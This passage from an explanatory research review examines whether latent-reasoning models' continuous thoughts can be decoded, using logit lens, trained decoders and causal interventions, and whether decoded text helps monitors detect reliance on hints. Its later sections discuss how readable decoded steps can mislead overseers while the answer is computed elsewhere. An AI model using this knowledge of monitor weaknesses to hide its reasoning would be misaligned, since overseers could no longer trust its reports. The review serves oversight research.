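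Training the model first to reproduce the text before an activation takes less compute and often worked about as well. But after two or three million examples, the oracles reproduced the preceding text on one test instead of answering the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still conclude that starting from an NLA is not currently the most practical route to a strong oracle. Bauer and colleagues expect it to become the better route eventually. They note that the experiment used LatentQA's questions, which they had found inadequate, so it may understate the benefit of starting from an NLA.

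## Can the steps of a continuous-thought model be read off its vectors?

On arithmetic problems, the logit lens often recovers intermediate results from a continuous-thought model's vectors. Researchers disagree about how to interpret those numbers, which also appear in models that never feed a vector back as input. On some tasks, the continuous-thought model gives the same answer when researchers remove its vectors.

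The lens is well suited to these vectors because a continuous thought starts as a last hidden state. Its top-ranked token is therefore the one the model would have written at that point.

### Does the model need its vectors?

Decoding the vectors is only worthwhile if the model uses them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and Llama do. They used grade-school arithmetic from GSM8k and two logic datasets, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. The logic datasets consist of made-up statements such as "Every kerpus is a yumpus", and the model has to work out which category an individual belongs to or what property it has.

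In one study, researchers stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of its six vectors and made the model answer. On the logic datasets, the model almost always gave its usual answer without any vectors. No latent-reasoning model needed more than 4% of its vectors on average before its answer stopped changing, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. On arithmetic, the vectors did affect the answer, but the number needed varied. Coconut needed about four of its six vectors on GPT-2 and little more than one on Llama.

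Although the vectors seem to do little on logic problems, Coconut got 98.0% right on ProsQA, while a GPT-2 trained to answer directly got 76.0%. But Coconut had also trained on thousands of written solutions, and the direct model had trained on none. To remove this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe adopted a design from an earlier study of CODI. They trained a single model to answer directly, after a written chain, or after continuous thoughts, with a control token to select the mode. All three modes share the same weights and training data. With this design, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without its vectors. Across the two logic datasets, the vectors made no difference to any Coconut model's score and changed CODI's by at most 0.4 points.

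Using the vectors also gave most of these three-way models little or no benefit on arithmetic. It added 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2 and 0.9 for Coconut on Llama, and slightly lowered the scores of the other two models. For CODI on Llama, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4 points, whereas the earlier study had found a gain of 4.9. But a model trained to answer directly may rely less on its vectors, so these figures could understate how much the vectors help an ordinary Coconut or CODI model.

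Aswal and colleagues removed the vectors from ordinary Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2. Coconut's arithmetic score fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's from 41.8% to about 25%. This test overstates how much the vectors contribute to reasoning. Coconut's 7.7% is less than half the score of a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, so removing the vectors must also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to lost reasoning.

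The logic results weaken Hao and colleagues' well-known suggestion that Coconut solves ProsQA by a kind of breadth-first search, in which a vector represents several possible paths at once and later vectors narrow them down. Their evidence was the probability the model gave each candidate category after each vector. Aswal and colleagues repeated this measurement. Coconut's top candidate was on a path to the right answer in 64% of problems after no vectors and 93% after four. In a control with the same training schedule but fixed pause tokens in place of the vectors, the figure rose from 65% to 97%. The pattern that looked like search is therefore just as clear in a model that feeds no vectors back.

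PrOntoQA may not require any search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a model can solve every PrOntoQA problem by always moving to the category with the most onward links, which is in effect the name the prompt mentions most often. They decoded only the arithmetic models, since looking for reasoning in vectors a model doesn't need makes little sense.

### Looking for a known solution

For each arithmetic problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each vector and searched them for the steps of a correct solution, which they call a trace. The search works backwards, so for Carmen's puzzles it starts from 70 at the answer position and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. It ignores plus and times signs because the lens rarely recovers them.

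Coconut on GPT-2 answered this problem correctly, and the whole trace was there:

| Vector | Numbers near the top of the list | Place in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | Inputs to 10 × 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 3 | None in the top three | |
| 4 | 5, 8 | Inputs to 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| 6 | 30 | Presumably an input to 30 + 40 |
| 7 | 70 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

Only six vectors go back into the model. The seventh is the model's output after the sixth, just before the marker that ends the latent reasoning. The results 30, 40 and 70 each rank first at their position. Coconut's training did not require a 30 in the second vector, so the example is more striking than it would be for a model trained to reproduce the steps.

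Across the problems this model answered correctly, the search found the dataset's solution 54% of the time. Many problems have other valid solutions, and accepting those raised the figure to 65%. It reached 93% when numbers from the question also counted as available inputs. This last change makes the test considerably easier. For Carmen's problem, the search then needs to find only 30 and 40 in the vectors, because 10, 3, 5 and 8 are in the question.

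For the other three models, the search found a valid trace in 65% to 71% of correct answers with that allowance, but in only 8% to 17% without it. These models apparently store intermediate results in their vectors but not the inputs, which attention can still retrieve from the question. A reader can usually fill in the missing inputs for a problem like Carmen's. This would be harder with a long document full of numbers, because many different calculations could produce the same result.

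Traces also get harder to find as solutions get longer. The rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2. The high rates are for two-step problems, which have only one intermediate result to find.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length, to check that ten tokens per vector were not enough to match almost any solution. They found one only 2% to 8% of the time, even when they took the best of five. This baseline is probably easy to beat, because a solution to another problem rarely uses this question's numbers or ends in its answer, so the search can fail whatever the vectors contain. A tougher comparison would keep the question and the answer and change only the intermediate results.

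Some of the failed searches, however, missed reasoning that was there. In one problem, the written solution adds three people's crabs in two steps. Coconut's vectors fit a version that adds all three numbers at once, which was not on the list of valid solutions. In another, the solution uses 30/100 for 30%, but the vectors showed only 30.

When a model answered wrongly, the search still found a correct trace 24% to 36% of the time, usually alongside a stronger wrong one. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to say how much she started with. Coconut answered 140. Its vectors decoded to 40, then 100, then 140, and the right answer, 60, ranked sixth at the answer position. A reader could tell from those numbers that the model had added the allowance instead of subtracting it. An overseer would want this kind of reading from a decoder,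 but here the experimenters already knew the correct solution.

### Recovering a solution nobody has supplied

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that doesn't need the solution in advance. It treats the highest-ranked whole number at each vector as the result of a step. It then lists the calculations that could have produced that number from the question's numbers, earlier results and numbers at nearby vectors, and tests these candidates by editing the question.

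A problem asks how many medals were given out if Ali has 22, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of the total. In CODI on Llama, the lens's top number at the third vector was 17, which could come from either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When the experimenters changed Ali's 22 to 23, the lens showed 18, as it should under both calculations. When they changed Izzy's 5 to 6, the first calculation gives 16 and the second gives 18, and the lens showed 16. When they changed the 10 to 20, the result stayed at 17, although the second calculation would give 7. So the vector behaved as if it contained 22 − 5. The same procedure recovered the remaining steps of the solution, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

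The full method makes three edits for each candidate step. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of the three checks, 84% when each had to pass two, and 67% when each had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the safest to rely on, because the wrong calculation in Ali's problem passed one check. But requiring all three passes can also reject genuine steps, since a model may make a mistake on the edited question or solve it in a different way.

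The method could be applied to only 460 of the 1,319 test problems, because every number had to be a single token and appear only once. Otherwise, the experimenters could not have known which number to change. The method also has to try every possible operation, which is feasible with four arithmetic operations but hard to extend to reasoning about people or plans.

Recovery was much less common when the model was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. A missing solution could then be a sign that an answer is unreliable, but it also leaves an overseer with little to read when the model is wrong, which is when an explanation is most needed.

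Coconut's recovery rate fell by as much as 49 points when the base model changed from GPT-2 to Llama, which is about ten times larger. CODI's changed by at most 8 points. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no reason to expect Coconut's vectors to become easier to read as models grow.

### Does the answer depend on the decoded numbers?

Editing the question tests whether a decoded number changes with the question as it should, but it can't show that the answer depends on that number. The model might compute 17 at the third vector and then reach 390 without using the 17. To test for dependence, researchers have to change the vector itself and keep the question the same.

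The earlier CODI study on Llama used problems with exactly two intermediate results. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. The researchers then overwrote one of these vectors with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy fell if those problems had a different intermediate result, but held up if they had the same one. When the fifth vector came from problems with a particular different result, the model sometimes gave the answer that would follow from that result. It did so much more often than with a random vector, which shows that the change did more than confuse the model.

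The model usually kept its original answer, though, because the question still supported it. So the researchers obscured the numbers in the question by averaging its activations over many versions of the same problem. Accuracy dropped to almost zero. Putting the original vectors back raised it to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well. This is good evidence that the decoded values are most of what the vectors contribute, and that CODI normally gets much of its answer directly from the question.

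CODI's use of vectors as working memory is limited. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, Liang and Pan (2026, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*) gave CODI tasks in which each step uses the result of the previous one. They could find the intermediate results in tasks with fewer than three steps, but in longer tasks the middle results were missing. The model carried out the last step at the answer token rather than during its latent reasoning. A monitor that decoded only the vectors would therefore miss part of the calculation.

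Aswal and colleagues compared more models with a method called causal tracing. They ran a model on one problem (the clean run) and then on another with a different answer (the corrupted run). In a third, patched run, they repeated the corrupted one but copied in activations from the clean run at chosen positions. They then measured how far the output moved back towards the clean one:

$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

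Here KL measures how much a run's predicted probabilities differ from those of the clean run. A score of 1 means the copied activations completely restored the clean output, and 0 means they had no effect. On arithmetic, copying the activations at all thought positions together restored much of the output for Coconut and CODI on GPT-2. On Llama, this still worked for CODI, as in the earlier study, but had a negligible effect for Coconut. On ProsQA, it had almost no effect in any model.

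The same study found the directions in each vector to which the model's error was most sensitive. For Coconut on GPT-2, these took up about 127 of the vector's 768 dimensions. Removing them lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model tested, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions made no difference, but greatly amplifying them could still change answers. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. The ProsQA evidence for this is fairly weak, because a vector amplified up to a hundredfold is unlike anything the model normally receives. The arithmetic result is more useful for decoding because it suggests which part of a vector a decoder should aim to describe, though it doesn't show what those directions mean.

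Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the most optimistic interpretation in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, calling the vectors faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process. They trained a linear map to turn a model's continuous thoughts into the activations at the end of written reasoning steps, and the results closely resembled the real activations. But the continuous thoughts and the step activations come from the same questions, so a map could do well by using information about the question that both contain. The baseline, which left the vectors unchanged, does not rule this out.

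Their interventions cast doubt on the claim. Removing every vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing a problem's vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing a written chain of thought changed 95.0%. Small edits designed to favour a particular answer changed the answer in 21.5% to 24.1% of cases. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors can steer the model. They can when an experimenter edits them, but the model may still make little use of them without intervention.

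### The same numbers in models that feed nothing back

Even if the numbers are there and sometimes affect the answer, they need not come from a latent chain of thought. Aswal and colleagues looked for such numbers in models without a latent chain, using the logit lens to count how often a thought position showed an intermediate result from the written solution. Their controls included the version with pause tokens, a model trained on written chains, and an untrained base model. They forced the last two to process thought positions that neither had learned to use. They also trained a version of Coconut with 30% of its training steps drawn from the wrong stage of the schedule.

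| Model | GPT-2: correct answers | GPT-2: positions with an intermediate result | Llama: correct answers | Llama: positions with an intermediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 1.4% | 0.4% | 7.7% | 30.7% |
| Written chain of thought | 41.9% | 28.2% | 53.3% | 27.4% |
| Pause tokens | 26.4% | 62.1% | 26.8% | 58.2% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 45.4% | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 30.8% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 9.0% |
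| CODI | 41.8% | 41.5% | 44.6% | 30.2% |

On GPT-2, intermediate results show up most often in the pause-token model, although it solves fewer problems than Coconut or CODI. A pause token still passes through every layer, so the model can attend to the question and compute an intermediate result such as 30 at that position, even though the result is never fed back as an input. Finding a 30 at a thought position is therefore no evidence that the model took a step, fed the result back and built on it.

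On Llama, Coconut with the disturbed schedule is the best of the latent models at arithmetic, but its thoughts are the least readable. It also barely uses them, since removing them lowers its score by only 2.4 points. On GPT-2, the same change to the schedule produced a model that scored higher without its thoughts (39.1%) than with them (30.8%).

The averages in the table are somewhat unfair to CODI because they hide large differences between positions. On GPT-2, it shows an intermediate result at 70% to 75% of its first, third, fifth and seventh positions and almost never at the ones in between. At its best positions, it is more readable than the pause-token model. Aswal and colleagues also object that the numbers don't follow the order of the written steps, but their test requires each vector to match the step with the same number. The trace in Carmen's problem would mostly fail this test,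 because the 30 ranks first at the second vector and the 40 at the fifth.

Coconut on Llama seems to have the intermediate results ready before the latent reasoning begins and then to repeat them. They appear at similar rates across positions, from 75% at the first to 68% at the last, and Aswal and colleagues found that the model's thoughts change little from one step to the next. This helps explain why Coconut shows so many intermediate results in this table yet lost up to 49 points in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's recovery test. Repeated results raise a count of matching numbers but don't help in a search for steps that lead from one to the next. Copying such thoughts between problems also has little effect on the answer.

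The controls weaken Dilgren and Wiegreffe's conclusion that these models probably solve arithmetic much as a model with a written chain does, by calculating intermediate results and combining them. They cast less doubt on the narrower finding that the intermediate results are readable. Aswal and colleagues did not try to recover complete solutions from the controls by editing the question, which would be a fairer comparison with that method. The evidence from overwriting vectors is strong enough to support the broader conclusion for CODI on Llama on short problems, but the available evidence for Coconut on Llama is against it.

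### Would it work without written solutions to learn from?

Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors are readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their results may be an artifact of this training, and expect that the logit lens may fail on models trained with less pressure to reason in words. Reinforcement learning on answers alone could produce such a model, because it would not favour vectors that resemble tokens.

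The controls partly support the objection. Although GPT-2 fine-tuned on written chains had never learned to use continuous thoughts, 28.2% of its forced thought positions showed an intermediate result, compared with 0.4% for the base model. Learning to write solutions evidently leaves readable numbers even at positions where the model isn't writing. But it doesn't guarantee readable thoughts, since the Coconut model with the disturbed schedule trained on the same solutions as the others, and on Llama its thoughts were less readable than the base model's.

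Huginn, the depth-recurrent model from Geiping and colleagues, is closer to the case that worries Dilgren and Wiegreffe. It learned to loop during pretraining on ordinary text, without a written step for each loop to replace. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted the logit lens to Huginn. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Lu and colleagues found evidence against both obvious accounts of the loops, that they gradually refine an answer or that they work through steps like those of a written chain. The readings also became less meaningful with more depth. This could reflect Huginn's training, or intermediate states in a loop may not need to resemble tokens. A continuous thought has to work as an input where the model normally receives words, while a state halfway through Huginn's loops only has to be useful to the next loop.

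## Can a decoder be trained to put continuous thoughts into words, and does the text help a monitor?

The logit lens lists only single tokens. A trained decoder could write out whole steps, and it might also work on vectors that don't resemble tokens. Researchers have built several such decoders for continuous-thought models. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave decoded text to monitors and found that it helped on arithmetic but not on everyday questions. Even on arithmetic, the logit lens's token lists helped more than a trained decoder's equations.

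### The label problem

Supervised training requires vectors paired with true descriptions. LatentQA could take the descriptions from the instructions that its target model had read. A continuous thought has no such text, and, as Chang and colleagues point out, the model's own training doesn't supervise the vectors directly. The solution to Carmen's puzzles contains a 30, but we don't know which of the six vectors, if any, contains it. The decoder is supposed to find that out.

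iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, informal notes by an independent researcher, describe the same circular problem. Someone writing training examples for an oracle would already need to know how to interpret the vectors.

Researchers have tried to avoid this by training the model to put a known step in each vector, by building the vectors from text, and by asking only questions that an experiment can answer.

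### Training each vector to contain a step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, decide in advance what each vector should contain. Alongside the continuous-thought model they train a decoder, a second language model of the same design. It receives only the $k$-th vector and has to write the $k$-th step of the written solution. For Carmen's puzzles, it should write 10 × 3 = 30 from the first vector and 5 × 8 = 40 from the second. If $z_k$ is the vector and $s_k$ the step, the decoder's loss is

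$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \log p(s_k \mid z_k)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct step. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the usual loss for the answer. The corrections also pass through the decoder into the reasoning model, so while the decoder learns to read the vectors, the model learns to produce vectors that the decoder can read.

Wei and colleagues supervised each latent step mainly to make training more stable. When they gave Coconut a fifth latent step, its accuracy sometimes collapsed, to 12.5% at worst. In the collapsed runs, the latent vectors had become nearly identical, and the logit lens showed numbers but hardly any plus or times signs. Supervising each step prevented the collapse. On GPT-2, it raised Coconut's arithmetic score from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% of a model that writes out its steps. CODI gained only 0.6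 points on GPT-2, but 3.4 on the one-billion-parameter Llama.

The decoder isn't needed to produce answers, so developers can discard it after training or keep it to read the vectors. Wei and colleagues illustrate reading the vectors with one worked example from GSM8k, which isn't enough to show how often the text is right. The method also requires a written solution for every training problem and control over the model's training, so an outsider can't apply it to a finished model. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) uses a related design for a model that also takes images. Its two losses, one for the answer and one for a written chain of thought, are both computed from the latent thoughts.

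### Making the vectors from text

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, start with the text and derive the vectors from it. In their system, FLaRe, an encoder compresses a solution written as bare equations into a code of eight vectors. A decoder then rebuilds the equations from the code, exactly in about 99% of held-out solutions. Each code therefore has a true description, the solution that went into it.

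The reasoning model has to produce a code of this kind from the question alone. It learns by flow matching, a technique related to the diffusion methods behind image generators. The researchers take the code $z$ of a correct solution and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z$$

The model receives the question and this mixture, and learns to predict $z - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the code. For a new question, it starts from pure noise and takes 20 small steps, each in the direction it predicts. The result is its latent thought, which it uses with the question to write an answer.

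Such a thought rarely matches the code of any real solution exactly, so the decoder has to tolerate errors. To train it to do so, the researchers add noise to the codes and replace 30% of the tokens in the encoder's input with random ones, while still requiring the decoder to write the clean solution. This makes the text cleaner than the thought, and the decoder could sometimes correct a mistake that an overseer would want to see. The decoder is also about three times as large as the reasoning model. Larger decoders gave better results, and the researchers suggest this may be because the encoder can leave out details that a strong decoder can fill in.

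The decoded text ended in the right answer for 62.6% of the GSM8k test problems, while the model answered 59.1% correctly from the same thoughts. So for at least 3.5% of the problems, the text was correct when the model's answer was wrong. The decoder can also produce ordinary sentences, but in that case it also receives the question as input, so a reader can't tell which details came from the thoughts.

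Ouali and colleagues first checked whether the decoded text contained every intermediate result of the reference solution, in the right order. It did for 46.0% of all test questions after the main stage of training and 48.6% after further self-training. With the logit lens, the rates were 38.5% for CODI and 19.1% for Coconut. The test was stricter for FLaRe, because the lens had to match only the first token of each number. As a control, they inserted six pauses into a model without latent reasoning and read it there, which gave a rate of 3.8%. This control is weaker than the one Aswal and colleagues used, because their model had learned to use its pause tokens and often showed intermediate results there.

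To test whether the answer depends on the thought, the researchers made a twin of each of 824 problems by changing one number. In the twin of Carmen's problem, each crossword might take 12 minutes, which changes the intermediate result from 30 to 36 and the answer from 70 to 76. They ran the model on the twin and inserted the resulting thought while the model answered the original question. If the answer comes from the thought, the model should output 76.

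FLaRe gave the twin's answer on 39.7% of the pairs before self-training and 37.3% after. CODI did so on 31.8% and Coconut on 7.3%. These rates are low partly because many of the inserted thoughts were already wrong. On pairs where the model could solve both problems without intervention, FLaRe gave the twin's answer 91.4% of the time before self-training and 76.1% after, compared with 68.4% for CODI.

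For the pairs in which the change affected an intermediate result, Ouali and colleagues also checked whether the decoded thought showed the twin's values.

| Model | Decoded thought shows the twin's values | Answer is the twin's | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, logit lens | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| CODI, logit lens | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe before self-training | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
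| FLaRe after self-training | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

When FLaRe gave the twin's answer, the decoded thought nearly always showed the twin's values too, which is the best result here for a trained decoder. But seeing a twin's value in the text is a much less reliable sign that the model gave the twin's answer. On about 40% of the pairs, the text showed a twin's value but the model gave some other answer. Ouali and colleagues attribute most of these cases to thoughts that went wrong after that value. If so, the text was right about the early step.

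Self-training is more worrying for an overseer, because it can make the steps more readable while making the answer depend on them less. The model generates eight thoughts for each new question, the decoder writes them out, and training keeps the solutions that end in the right answer. A further loss rewards correct answers directly. Self-training raised accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1% and made the decoded text slightly easier to match to the reference solution. But when given a thought from another question, the model answered 21.6% of problems correctly, up from 5.9% before self-training. With no thought at all, it solved 39.3%.

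### Asking only what an experiment can answer

Both of these methods require changes to how the reasoning model is trained. iter.ca wanted an oracle that works without those changes, partly because companies may one day release latent reasoning models without their training data. Using a CODI model built on the one-billion-parameter Llama, the researcher trained an oracle to predict how removing a latent step would affect the final answer, predict the final answer early, and recover the question from the latent reasoning and the answer. The correct responses for all three tasks come from the model's input or from running the model, so nobody has to interpret the vectors to produce them.

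The oracle's statements were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it answered "72", which was the final answer. The researcher suggests that because every training task involved the final answer, the oracle learned to predict answers but learned little about the steps that lead to them. These are unpolished notes with no error rates, and Claude Code did most of the development, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to larger projects too. An experiment can provide true labels for the model's inputs, its outputs, and what changes when a vector is missing, but none of these labels describes a step.

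The researcher also considered a kind of CODI in reverse, which would use reinforcement learning to find ordinary text that leaves the model in the same hidden state as a continuous thought. Like a natural language autoencoder, this method would need no labels, but Chalnev's arithmetic test suggests that the text might still omit a value such as 30.

### Detecting that a hint changed the answer

A monitor may not need a full account of the reasoning if it only has to detect one kind of behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues tried to detect reliance on hints. They added remarks such as "I think the answer is 70 but I'm curious to hear what you think" to questions, and compared the model's answers with and without the remark. They counted a case as reliance if adding the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. The monitor was given only the run with the hint and had to predict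 whether the model would have answered differently without it.

The hints were always correct. A wrong hint would have made the task too easy. These models rarely reach a particular wrong answer on their own, so an answer that matched the hint would be enough to show that the model had relied on it.

Ferreira and colleagues compared four models built on the one-billion-parameter Llama: one that answers directly, one that writes a chain of thought, CODI, and a SIM-CoT version of CODI. The original latent models did not follow the hints. On GSM8k, a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all four models to use hints, which brought accuracy above 93% with a hint and barely changed it without one. During fine-tuning, they saved versions that relied on hints to different degrees, and they tested the monitors on all of them.

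The simplest monitor flagged every answer that matched the hint. The text monitors were language models fine-tuned to detect reliance on the hint from the hinted question and the model's output. For the latent models, some text monitors also received the lens's top ten tokens for each vector or the text from SIM-CoT's decoder. Another monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer tokens. Training these monitors required no descriptions of the vectors, because comparing the two runs shows whether the hint changed the answer. Ramjee avoided the label problem similarly, by defining a harmful latent state as one that leads to an immoral answer once the second trigger is present.

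The table gives average AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance. They are calculated from the scores that Ferreira and colleagues report on two further datasets and the change from the original ones.

| Task | What the monitor used | Direct answer | Written chain | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Match with the hint | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | Question and visible output | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
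| Arithmetic | The same, plus logit lens tokens | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Arithmetic | The same, plus decoder text | – | – | – | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic | Probe on the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Everyday questions | Match with the hint | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Everyday questions | Question and visible output | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Everyday questions | The same, plus logit lens tokens | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
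| Everyday questions | The same, plus decoder text | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Everyday questions | Probe on the answer | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

On arithmetic, the lens's tokens closed most of the gap between the latent models and the model with a written chain. The text from SIM-CoT's decoder did little to close it, even though Wei and colleagues had trained that decoder to write the steps. On everyday questions, neither kind of decoded text made much difference. The probe was the most consistent monitor, but not the best in every case.

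Written chains helped the monitor on arithmetic because they often contradicted the answer. In one, the last step was 16 / 20 × 100 = 80, and the model then answered 60. The chain and the answer disagreed in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday questions the figures were 26% and 7%, since a model can usually write a few sentences to support whichever option the hint favours. Ferreira and colleagues confirmed the role of these contradictions by pairing the hint-driven answers with randomly chosen chains from other questions, which raised the monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

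The decoded text also helps explain the results. On arithmetic, SIM-CoT's decoder wrote well-formed equations, but they were often repetitive or hard to relate to the problem. For a question about buying ice cream and milk at a discount, it wrote 2 × 2 = 4 once and 4 × 0.5 = 2 five times, and the model answered 6. On everyday questions, it repeated stock sentences. When asked where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, the model chose Fort Knox, but the decoder wrote "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" for several of the vectors.

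A monitor given such sentences still scored 0.80, since it was also given the question and the answer. A good monitoring score is therefore no evidence that the decoded text is true. The collapse may be partly because the decoder was trained on only about 7,600 everyday questions, compared with about 386,000 arithmetic problems. The vectors may also contain little information, because latent models can often answer everyday questions equally well without them.

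The scores may also overstate how well the monitors detect reliance on the hint. Every hint was correct, so a hint could switch the model to the hinted answer only on questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong. A monitor can therefore do well by estimating how difficult the question is for that model. This would explain how a text monitor reached 0.87 on the direct-answer model, whose output is just a number. The probe could be using the same shortcut if the activations at the answer reflect difficulty. Testing on questions of equal difficulty for the model would help show whether the monitors detect reliance or difficulty.

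On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, most monitors lost little accuracy, but decoded text lost most of its advantage. The monitor scored 0.83 with lens tokens and 0.81 without them for CODI, and 0.79 and 0.78 for SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's most common lens tokens were equals signs and digits on GSM8k, but forms of the word "answer" on SVAMP. On a second set of everyday questions, the probe fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53, almost chance, for SIM-CoT. It did better on the models without continuous thoughts, scoring 0.88 for direct answers and 0.76 for written chains.

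Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to a model's internals matter more for monitoring than whether the reasoning is latent. Their arithmetic results support this for one small model and a habit the researchers trained into it. The results on the second set of everyday questions fit less well, because there the probe failed most on the latent models.

### Plausible steps that the answer may not need

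SIM-CoT's training objective explains why a decoder can write good steps that have no influence on the answer. The loss for the steps falls when the decoder can recover 10 × 3 = 30 from the first vector, and the loss for the answer falls when the model outputs 70. Neither loss requires the model to use the 30 to compute the 70. A model could store the 30 where the decoder can find it but compute the 70 from the question without using it, and both losses would be low. The text would then describe the vector accurately but mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer, much as an unfaithful chain of thought does.

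Even if the model's answer depended on the vectors, it might depend on a feature of them that the decoder has never learned to describe. Aswal and colleagues point out that stronger supervision may make a model rely more on its latent thoughts without making the reasoning in them faithful. They call the danger false interpretability, meaning that overseers may watch readable features while something else in the model determines its behavior.

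The sentences about vacations show a different failure, because they probably don't describe even the vectors accurately. A decoder trained on written steps learns what such steps usually look like, and it can produce common text when a vector contains little information it can use. The error is easy to spot here because a holiday house has nothing to do with gold. On arithmetic, the same failure would look like reasoning, because the typical output is a short equation using numbers from the question.

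Ferreira and colleagues suggest that future models could reserve some latent positions and train them for monitoring. The same difficulty would arise, because training could make those positions support accurate labels on the training examples while the reasoning that matters happens elsewhere.

### Could vectors be easier to oversee than text?

The online essay *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that the move from text to vectors may be good for safety, while most safety researchers treat it as a loss. Its writer puts the chance that the main point is wrong at about 80%. The essay compares future latent models with powerful future models that reason in text. The written chains of thought of those models could be much harder to read than today's, because training on answers also shapes the chain. Keeping reasoning in text has less value if the text becomes unreadable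 anyway.

The essay argues that continuous thoughts are less exposed to this pressure because they already look very different from output. A single vector may also contain an idea that would otherwise be spread over many tokens, each influenced by the others, so a good decoder could examine that idea on its own. iter.ca adds that a model can easily control what it writes in a chain of thought, but probably has less control over how a decoder will interpret its vectors. Models that learn to write deceptive chains of thought might also become deceptive in general, and latent reasoning could reduce that risk. iter.ca still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

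The argument depends heavily on compression, which the essay calls its weakest point because one vector may mix many ideas. A reader replied that latent models may not compress whole thoughts into single vectors. The experiments give this doubt some support. CODI on GPT-2 shows intermediate results at every other position, Coconut on Llama mostly repeats the same ones, and FLaRe's decoder reads eight vectors together.

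It's also unclear whether unfaithful vectors are harder to produce than unfaithful text. Ramjee got GPT-2 to give moral answers after immoral reasoning, but only by training it on examples that paired the two. A model can also bypass the vectors entirely. After self-training, FLaRe still solved 39.3% of the problems with no thought, and even a perfect reading of its thoughts would not explain those answers. Nor do vectors escape the pressure on visible text in a system like SIM-CoT, which trains them to produce approved text.

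Another reader objected that written tokens force a model to pass through states that people can understand, while a model that never has to write could use a far more convoluted procedure. But the reader was unsure how much this matters, because in either design nearly all of the computation happens between the layers and is never written as tokens.

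## Can decoders follow several steps of computation that an ordinary model never writes down?

Ordinary language models, which feed no vectors back as input, can take a few steps of reasoning before they write an answer. Decoders can often identify the intermediate results. It is much harder to use decoders to determine the order in which the model reached those results, or whether the answer depended on them.

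Suppose a model answers Carmen's puzzle problem with only "70". A decoder might report a concept present at one point, such as time spent on crosswords, or an intermediate result, such as 30. Or it might report that the model worked out 30 and 40 separately and then added them. An overseer needs this last kind of report to follow the reasoning, but a single activation can hardly support it, because a vector containing 30, 40 and 70 doesn't record which number produced which.

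### How many steps can a model take silently?

Researchers often study these unwritten steps with multi-hop questions, which chain several facts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The spider, which the prompt doesn't name, is called the bridge entity.

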